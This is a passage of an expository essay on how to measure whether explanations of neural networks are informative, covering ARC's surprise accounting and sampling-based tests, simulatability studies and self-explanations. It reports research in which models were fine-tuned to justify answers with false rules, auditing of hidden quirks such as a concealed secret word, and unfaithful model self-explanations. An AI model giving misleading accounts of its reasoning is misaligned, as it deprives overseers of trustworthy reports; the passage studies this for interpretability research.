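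The new explanation's failures were also useful, because Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand some networks only by trying to prove good bounds for them and failing. When they inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every pair of points varied between pairs. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7%.

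A poor bound is weaker evidence than a good one, though, because someone with a better idea might get a useful bound from the same explanation. Nobody has a mechanical way to translate an explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset program may have been unnecessary. The measure is general, but applying it here took a good deal of group theory.

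### Why proof may be too strict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that provable guarantees can ever work for large networks. Jacob Hilton explains why in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is also hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because they know of no pattern that would make it otherwise, but a proof seemed out of reach when Hilton was writing.

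ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. The guess can change when someone finds more structure. Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. If they find strong connections from one curve-detecting neuron to another in a later layer, they conclude that the first helps activate the second, without first proving that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the effect.

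ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. ARC's estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were, because ARC estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. But heuristic estimates lack the main safeguard of a proof, which is that a wrong interpretation only weakens the bound. If the interpretation behind a heuristic estimate is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low.

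What makes a heuristic estimate reasonable, if it doesn't have to be provably right? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, then in the simplest version of this principle

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

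For example, if the argument already implies that an estimated accuracy of 90% is two points too low, the estimate should have been 92%.

### Counting surprise in bits

A heuristic explanation provides no guaranteed bound, so it needs another kind of score. Hilton proposes surprise accounting, which asks how surprising the model's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

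An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation measures how many things about the model had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The other term is the surprise that remains in the model's behaviour given the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so we can add them.

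Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. Every gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT, which reverses the value. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and the problem is to explain why.

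Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The total is 256 bits, all of them used to describe the behaviour.

We first notice that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each of the 256 outputs is now TRUE with a probability of 0.75. The total is 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

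Next, we can match each wire in the top half with the corresponding wire in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the remaining seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. This explanation takes 15 bits, one for each pair, plus 1 bit for the final OR.

The matched input wires always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If two matched gates are different kinds, their outputs are also opposite, but if they are the same kind, their outputs agree half the time. Since we haven't yet looked at the gates, we average over both cases, so the correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 by the final gate. The final OR outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE, which now has probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

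Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this takes another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the opposite of "a and b" is "not a, or not b", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Describing the behaviour given the explanation now takes 0 bits, and the total is 23 bits.

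The remaining 23 bits mean that about one random circuit in eight million would have this structure. Hilton built the structure deliberately, by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy of it for the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. In general, if the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

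Surprise accounting deals well with the degenerate explanations from earlier. Repeating that the circuit output TRUE on all 256 inputs only moves the 256 bits from the behaviour to the explanation. A full printout of the gates doesn't help on its own either, because running the printed circuit on every input still gives 256 surprising results. An explanation that doesn't depend on the circuit leaves the behaviour as surprising as before.

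It measures partial progress less well. The pattern of NOTs is most of what one needs to understand the circuit, but it takes 15 bits to state and saves barely more than 15, so someone who judged each step by the total would think they had learned almost nothing.

### The choice of reference class

The count of 23 bits assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and that each wire was as likely to have a NOT as to lack one. Such a set of alternatives, with their probabilities, is called a reference class. The circuit itself gives us no reason to choose this reference class over another.

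Suppose a gate could also have been an XOR, which outputs TRUE if its inputs differ, or an XNOR, which outputs TRUE if they are the same. If all four kinds are equally likely, it costs 2 bits to notice that the last gate is an OR. It also costs 2 bits to notice that a gate in the bottom half is the right partner for the one in the top half. The correlation between the halves now shrinks to an eighth at each layer instead of a half, because we know less about what an unidentified gate does. It is only −1/512 by the final gate. The same explanations of the same circuit then have different totals:

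| What the explanation mentions | AND or OR | AND, OR, XOR or XNOR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR | 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 | 2 + 106.25 = 108.25 |
| Final OR and NOTs | 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 | 17 + 106.01 = 123.01 |
| Final OR, NOTs and all gates | 23 + 0 = 23 | 31 + 0 = 31 |

The complete explanation is the best by a wide margin in both columns. But the pattern of NOTs gives a tiny improvement in one column and a loss of almost 15 bits in the other, so the choice of reference class can change which of two partial explanations is better. This matters because researchers have only partial explanations for most real networks.

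When a reader asked about the surprise assigned to the OR gate, Hilton agreed that considering only ANDs and ORs was "somewhat arbitrary". He called the arbitrary choice of reference class an obstacle to formalizing heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. He said ARC was preparing a paper on this and related topics, but the core issue was still unresolved. In the theory of description length, an invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the language to a constant, but that constant can be larger than the difference in length between two explanations.

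### Surprise accounting on trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* tries the method on very small trained networks. It defines a full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

One of these networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest, which in this case is just the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network's decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. They spent 14 bits on the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, and 4 bits on which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the regions. In the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which costs another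 22 bits. The total is about 40 bits, and the researchers think this plausibly matches the optimisation that training performed. (The count again relies on a reference class, in which each parameter was equally likely to be positive or negative.)

ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It does not yet understand one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons do. One roughly stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones in their own design, so the design doesn't explain how the trained network does the task.

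### Regularities with no deeper reason

These networks learned purely mathematical tasks. A language model also learns facts about the world, many of which have no explanation inside the model. If it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it does so because the same continuation appeared in its training data. An explanation of the model has to take some facts like this as given.

It is not obvious which regularities an explanation should be allowed to take as given. If it could assume any regularity, it could assume "the model is honest whenever anyone asks it to be" and explain nothing that matters. Counting bits helps a little, since a complicated assumption should take more bits to state than a simple one, but the number of bits again depends on the reference class.

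An explanation can also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that ice floats and that frozen pipes burst, but has never connected the two. We could shorten the explanation by deriving both facts from the expansion of water as it freezes. This would lower the total surprise, but the explanation would describe a connection that the model doesn't make. If we judge explanations by compression alone, we will favour the best theory of the data, even when the model uses a worse one.

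The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view, suggests treating the data and the model differently. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help instead of relationship advice, so it is fine to learn this from samples. The model needs more care, because training has optimised its parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. On this approach, an explanation could take only facts about the model's inputs from samples, and would have to account for the model's honesty. The post adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

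### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a test that is easier to apply than surprise accounting. The test, described in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), is whether an explanation can help an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs does.

Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. The algorithm gets the network's weights θ, an explanation π, and about as much time as those runs would take. It passes only if its squared error is no larger than that of sampling.

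It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it is based on the structure of the network and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of this. Its example is a network with n-bit inputs whose average output, according to a simple argument, should be 0. If the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further information would give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to expect the other outputs to be 1 as well.

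ARC wants such estimates for events too rare to appear in samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the three are independent can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

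An explanation could pass the first version of the test by containing the average output, much as the bank could explain a score of 0.20 by repeating it. ARC addresses this by giving the network a second input c and requiring estimates that are accurate on average over random values of c. An explanation about as long as the list of weights is usually too short to list the answer for every c, so it has to contain something more general.

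The reader in this test is an algorithm, which avoids having to decide what a person finds understandable. But ARC expects that the explanations could be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, so a person might learn nothing from an explanation that passes the test.

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They calculate how each layer changes the distribution by tracking the means, the covariances and, if necessary, higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, the method can reach a sufficiently small error about n times faster than sampling,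 where n is the network's width.

In experiments on networks of width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero.

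Random networks need no explanation π because they have no learned structure to describe. The result therefore supports ARC's idea of assuming no structure by default, but it doesn't show how to use an explanation of a trained network. *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough. In 2026, ARC started a public contest for better estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* again restricts the task to random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

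*A Mike's-Eye View* returns to compression to describe learned structure. Its example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training program and a random seed form a short, exact description of the network. But this description is almost useless for answering questions, because one would have to repeat the whole training run first. The post suggests that a good explanation might include a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. It says that ARC has not yet found a non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

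Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can train a network, it can also find an explanation of that network. He thinks this second bet is less likely than not to be right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

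## Informative as helping someone predict the model

In the Alignment Research Center's test, an algorithm uses an explanation to estimate a network's average output. More commonly, a reader, either a person or another model, uses the explanation to predict what the network will do with particular inputs. The explanation is informative for that reader if they predict better with it than without it. A rule that holds for 95% of loan applicants gets credit on this test because a reader who relies on it will usually be right, but it gets none under Günther and colleagues' criterion. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim about a network's workings should be predictive in this way, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

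### Simulatability

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their forward simulation test, the person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In their counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for a changed version of the input.

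An explanation that only repeats the output helps with forward simulation but not with counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader already knows the output and has to predict what would happen if the input changed, for example whether the bank would lend to the same applicant if their debts were 10,000.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a language model whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the person will expect it to answer yes about starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled them, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

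Readers can often guess what a model will do without any explanation, so Hase and Bansal first measured how well people predicted without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call the difference the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

They also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 1 − accuracy without the explanation. If a reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points and the normalised gain is 25%, because the reader now avoids a quarter of the earlier errors. A misleading explanation has a negative gain.

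How much an explanation helps someone predict the model depends on the reader. A full printout of the weights is almost no help to a person, but a program that can run them can use it to predict the model very well.

### Measuring the gain in bits

Information theory offers a version of this measure with an ideal reader. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, consider explanations that pick out k of the model's inputs, such as the ten most important words in a review. They choose the inputs S that maximise the mutual information between the selected inputs X_S and the model's output Y:

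I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

H is average surprise in bits, as in Hilton's surprise accounting. H(Y) is how surprising the output is to someone who knows only how often the model gives each answer, and H(Y | X_S) is how surprising it remains after they see the selected inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that the best method picks, for each input x, the set S that minimises the expected value of log 1/P(Y | x_S). That expected value is the average length of the message needed to tell someone who has seen only x_S what the model's output is.

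Nobody can calculate P(Y | x_S) for every possible selection from a large input, so Chen and colleagues train a second network to predict the model's output from the selected inputs. The accuracy of its predictions, measured in bits, gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The second network is a proxy reader, a model that stands in for the person who receives the explanation. (Wehner and colleagues trained one for explanations of reward functions.)

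This treats all readers as if they knew the same things. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (Jung and Nardelli, 2020) adds a variable u for what the user already understands about the case, and measures the explanation e by the conditional mutual information I(e; ŷ | u), where ŷ is the model's prediction.

Suppose that half of all applicants have high incomes, that half have low debts, that the two are independent, and that the bank lends only to people with both. The explanation reveals whether an applicant's debts are low. Its value to two different readers is:

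- reader who knows the income: H(ŷ | income) − H(ŷ | income, debts) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits
- reader who knows the debts: H(ŷ | debts) − H(ŷ | debts) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 bits

The first reader starts with half a bit of surprise because the bank always refuses people with low incomes and is equally likely to approve or refuse people with high incomes. If we don't condition on what the reader knows, the explanation scores 0.31 bits, which is wrong for both readers.

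Jung and Nardelli show that, for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the best explanation consists of the inputs that best predict the output in a regression that already includes u. The user has to supply u for a sample of cases. In their demonstration, on patches of an aerial photograph, u comes from a formula (the average brightness of nearby pixels) instead of a user, so we don't know how well the method would work with people.

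Both measures also assume that the reader knows how the explanation and the output are related across all cases. They measure what the reader learns about one output, not about the model. If e could be anything, ŷ itself would score best, because repeating the output removes all surprise about it. Chen and colleagues and Jung and Nardelli avoid this only by limiting explanations to a few of the inputs. Counterfactual simulation avoids it by testing the reader on a different case.

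### Pando

People who study a model with an interpretability tool usually also look at the model's answers, and may ask it to explain itself. If that would have been enough to predict the model's behaviour, the tool gets credit it doesn't deserve. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Avoiding it requires a black-box baseline, which measures how well the same people predict the model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone.

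Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow hidden rules. Each copy answers yes or no to one kind of question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Every case has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. Each hidden rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might advise buying a car if and only if the car is used.

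A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to answer by the true rule but to explain their answers with a false rule that uses none of the same fields.

The reader consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 is given ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and writes a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other cases, and the table shows the percentage it predicted correctly. For the models that had learned no explanations, the last column scores whether GPT-5.1 named the right fields.

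| What the reader gets besides ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations | Right fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

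Only the reader in the second row sees the model's explanations. True explanations help this reader more than any tool does. With false explanations, it does worse than with no help and names fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

If the model gives no explanations or false ones, only the two gradient methods reliably help, with gains of roughly 3 to 5 points. The better of the two is relevance patching, which calculates a modified gradient. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows influence from the input through the network's features to its answer, never beat the examples alone by more than about half a point, and sometimes do worse. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, so the advantage of plain gradients is not large compared to the noise, but the methods ranked much the same on all three kinds of question. The gains are larger when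 the reader has less other information. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

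The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between the probability of a yes and ½. A tool can increase this distance only by changing the probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits how large the average change can be for a given amount of information from the tool. If the tool's output W contains nothing new about the answer Y, the gain is zero. For a gain of 5 percentage points, W has to contain at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of new information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

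This limit applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A real reader may miss something that follows from the ten examples, and a tool could then help without adding any information. The results leave some room for such help. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses the fact that the rule is a small decision tree. It generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among them. Without looking inside the model, it predicts 77.1% of answers correctly for models without explanations, close to the result with gradients. For models with false explanations it gets 78.5%, almost as much as relevance patching. In Günther and colleagues' terms, the program starts with a smaller background class, which helps nearly as much as the best tool.

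### Naming the right fields

The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the reader named. Zhong and colleagues count a field as part of the rule if changing it alone changes the model's answer more than 1% of the time. Relevance patching raises the F1 score by 16.8 points but the accuracy of predictions by only 4.7.

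The two differ because knowing the fields isn't enough to apply the rule. A tree that uses four fields contains fifteen yes-or-no questions, many with their own numerical thresholds, and a reader can't work them all out from ten examples. For these trees, relevance patching improves the field score from 34.0 to 56.7, but the reader still predicts only 60.8% of answers correctly, up from 57.2%. A reader can therefore learn something true and useful about a model without becoming much better at predicting it. The field score measures this learning, but calculating it requires knowing the right fields, which Zhong and colleagues knew because they had planted the rules.

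They also investigated why most tools failed. Each tool effectively gives every field an importance score, and they measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was in the rule. Being in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients, and about 2% or less for the sparse autoencoder methods. It also accounted for about 2% for the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, while which field it was accounted for 47%.

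In one case given to the model that recommends every used car, the most active sparse autoencoder features had labels about BMWs, vehicle safety and car models. These labels may well be accurate, since the prompt described a BMW, but the features would have been active whether or not the brand affected the decision. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if a field changed slightly, which is much closer to what the reader needs to know.

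This setting favours interpretability tools in that its rules are short and its fields are clearly labelled. It is unfavourable in that the reader can't choose which cases to ask about, the models are small, and a better reader might find a tool's output useful. Zhong and colleagues partly checked this last possibility by having an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to design a better reader. The best one improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points and found no new source of information inside the models.

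### Behaviour that nobody planted

A tool might do better or worse on behaviour that arises by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of examples by having an AI investigator look for odd responses to real users' prompts, edit the prompts, and see which edits changed the response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

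The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, sees the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changes it by 15 or less. They give the reader one of three tools that describe the network's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, or a language model trained to put activations into words.

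None of the tools helped the reader predict the model better than it could from the conversation alone. This was true for both models studied, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the reader. The tools changed the reader's predictions, but misled it about as often as they helped. Their descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For one tool, only 0.6% of the true claims came with an explicit statement that one thing caused the other.

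This resembles the explanation for the failures in Pando, where the tools revealed what the network represented but not how it used those representations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, so their result doesn't conflict with the success of gradients in Pando.

Earlier studies had found that tools like these help auditors discover quirks that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for example, the auditor can look in the activations for a word unrelated to the prompt. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt already, so no such concept stands out. The fields in Pando are also in the prompt, which may be why sparse autoencoders failed there even though the rules were planted.

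Anyone who can run these models could make the edit and observe the result, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for attributions. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they see their test as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a possible test without revealing this in its output. We have less reason to trust a tool on those questions if it doesn't help with ones whose answers we can check.

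### Models' explanations of themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers. Mayne and colleagues tested such explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned rows from seven datasets into questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Five other language models then predicted the model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer.

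Every model's explanations improved readers' predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. That share was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to a wrong prediction.

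Results with human readers are less encouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews earlier experiments, several of which found no clear benefit from explanations. In one, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on text classifiers and couldn't establish that any of them helped people predict a classifier's output for a given input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale.

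People apparently can't tell which explanations help them predict a model. Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict how much it helped with counterfactual simulation. In Hong and Roth's study, one participant abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive explanation that compared mail carriers to people with more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, but the explanation was unrelated to how the model would answer that next question.

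### When an explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's output without teaching them anything about the model. The simplest way is to encode the output in the explanation. Suppose the bank highlights an applicant's income whenever it lends and their debts whenever it refuses. A reader who notices the pattern can predict every decision from the highlighting alone. Chen and colleagues' method can produce such a code, because it trains the selecting network and the reading network together and nothing in the training prevents it.

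Counterfactual simulation prevents this by showing the reader the output from the start. But an explanation can still help the reader solve the task. If a model is usually right, a reader who can work out the right answer will usually predict the model's output, so a good textbook would count as an explanation of every competent model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning improved its predictions by 18 to 24 points, while seeing a short justification written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. However, in one of their successful examples, the task was to predict a model's answer to a question about the founding of the Office of Eastern Medicine. The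 reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentions no such office, and a reader needs to know very little about the model to use that fact.

To find out how much of the gain is specific to the model, one can give the reader a different model's explanation. Hong and Roth did this with the reasoning of Llama-3-8B, which was worth 24.0 points for predicting Llama itself and still worth 18.2 on average for predicting the other two models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

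| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation is always better than another model's, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain in prediction remains when a different model writes the explanation. So the reader mostly learned how a sensible model that gave this answer might have reasoned. This can be real information about the model, since sensible models do reason similarly, but another model could also provide it.

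The evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's own descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference labels, compared to 70 for a similar-sized Qwen model. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 64, but this rose to 74 after they first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing the same internal format. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and each other, and found that each model's predictions about itself were only as accurate as the other model's predictions about it.

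Another control is to choose test questions where solving the task doesn't help the reader predict the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, keep a generated question only if the model and the reader answer it differently. A reader who uses their own answer as the prediction will then be wrong, and has to use the model's reasoning to do better.

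Hase and Potts used this kind of test to train models to reason in ways that let a reader predict their behavior. Training raised the reader's score by 35 points when the reader had to judge whether a cue planted in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed the model's answer. On the general questions, it raised the score by about 2 points. Planted cues make the experiment clean, but the model only has to learn to mention one kind of influence, so success with them may reveal little about explanations in general.

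### Whose predictions count

The gain also depends on how good the reader is. In Hong and Roth's experiment with yes-or-no questions, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, mostly because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Normalising the gain corrects for part of this, but not for cases where the effect changes direction. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

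Researchers usually respond by using the same reader for every explanation they compare, as Zhong and colleagues do, or by averaging over several readers, as Mayne and colleagues do. This makes comparisons between explanations fair, but it doesn't make a language model a good substitute for a person. On the questions that Hong and Roth gave to people, their language model agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. The ideal reader of information theory isn't a good substitute either, since it could predict the model from a printout of the weights.

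The result also depends on the choice of test questions. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the test question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the test question is almost the same as the original, the reader can repeat the original answer without using the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study with people, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers altered the questions.

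Mayne and colleagues solve this by using real cases that differ from the original in at most two columns of a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. This works because someone has already chosen which facts about a patient to record. Pando relies on ten named fields in the same way. Simulatability itself needs no feature map, but both experiments used lists of meaningful quantities to decide which cases were similar enough for a fair test.

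## Informative as matching the model's internal causes

A reader can predict a model well without knowing how it works. The bank's two-line formula, for example, would do well in a simulatability test without matching the model's internal computation. For many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, an informative explanation must describe an algorithm whose steps correspond to causes inside the network. Changing one of those causes should change the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's output.

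The theory behind this view is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. The network implements the algorithm if, under some suitable translation between them, interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other.

### Swapping an internal state

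Suppose a network reads four numbers, each 0 or 1, as two pairs. It should answer "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, it should answer "yes" to 1, 1, 0, 0 and to 1, 0, 0, 1, but "no" to 1, 0, 0, 0. Psychologists use versions of this task, called hierarchical equality, to test abstract reasoning in children and animals.

One algorithm for the task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another stores the first number and works out everything else in a single final step. Both give the right answer for all 16 inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which algorithm the network uses, if it uses either.

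Geiger and colleagues built a small network for this task by hand. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. With d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network computes

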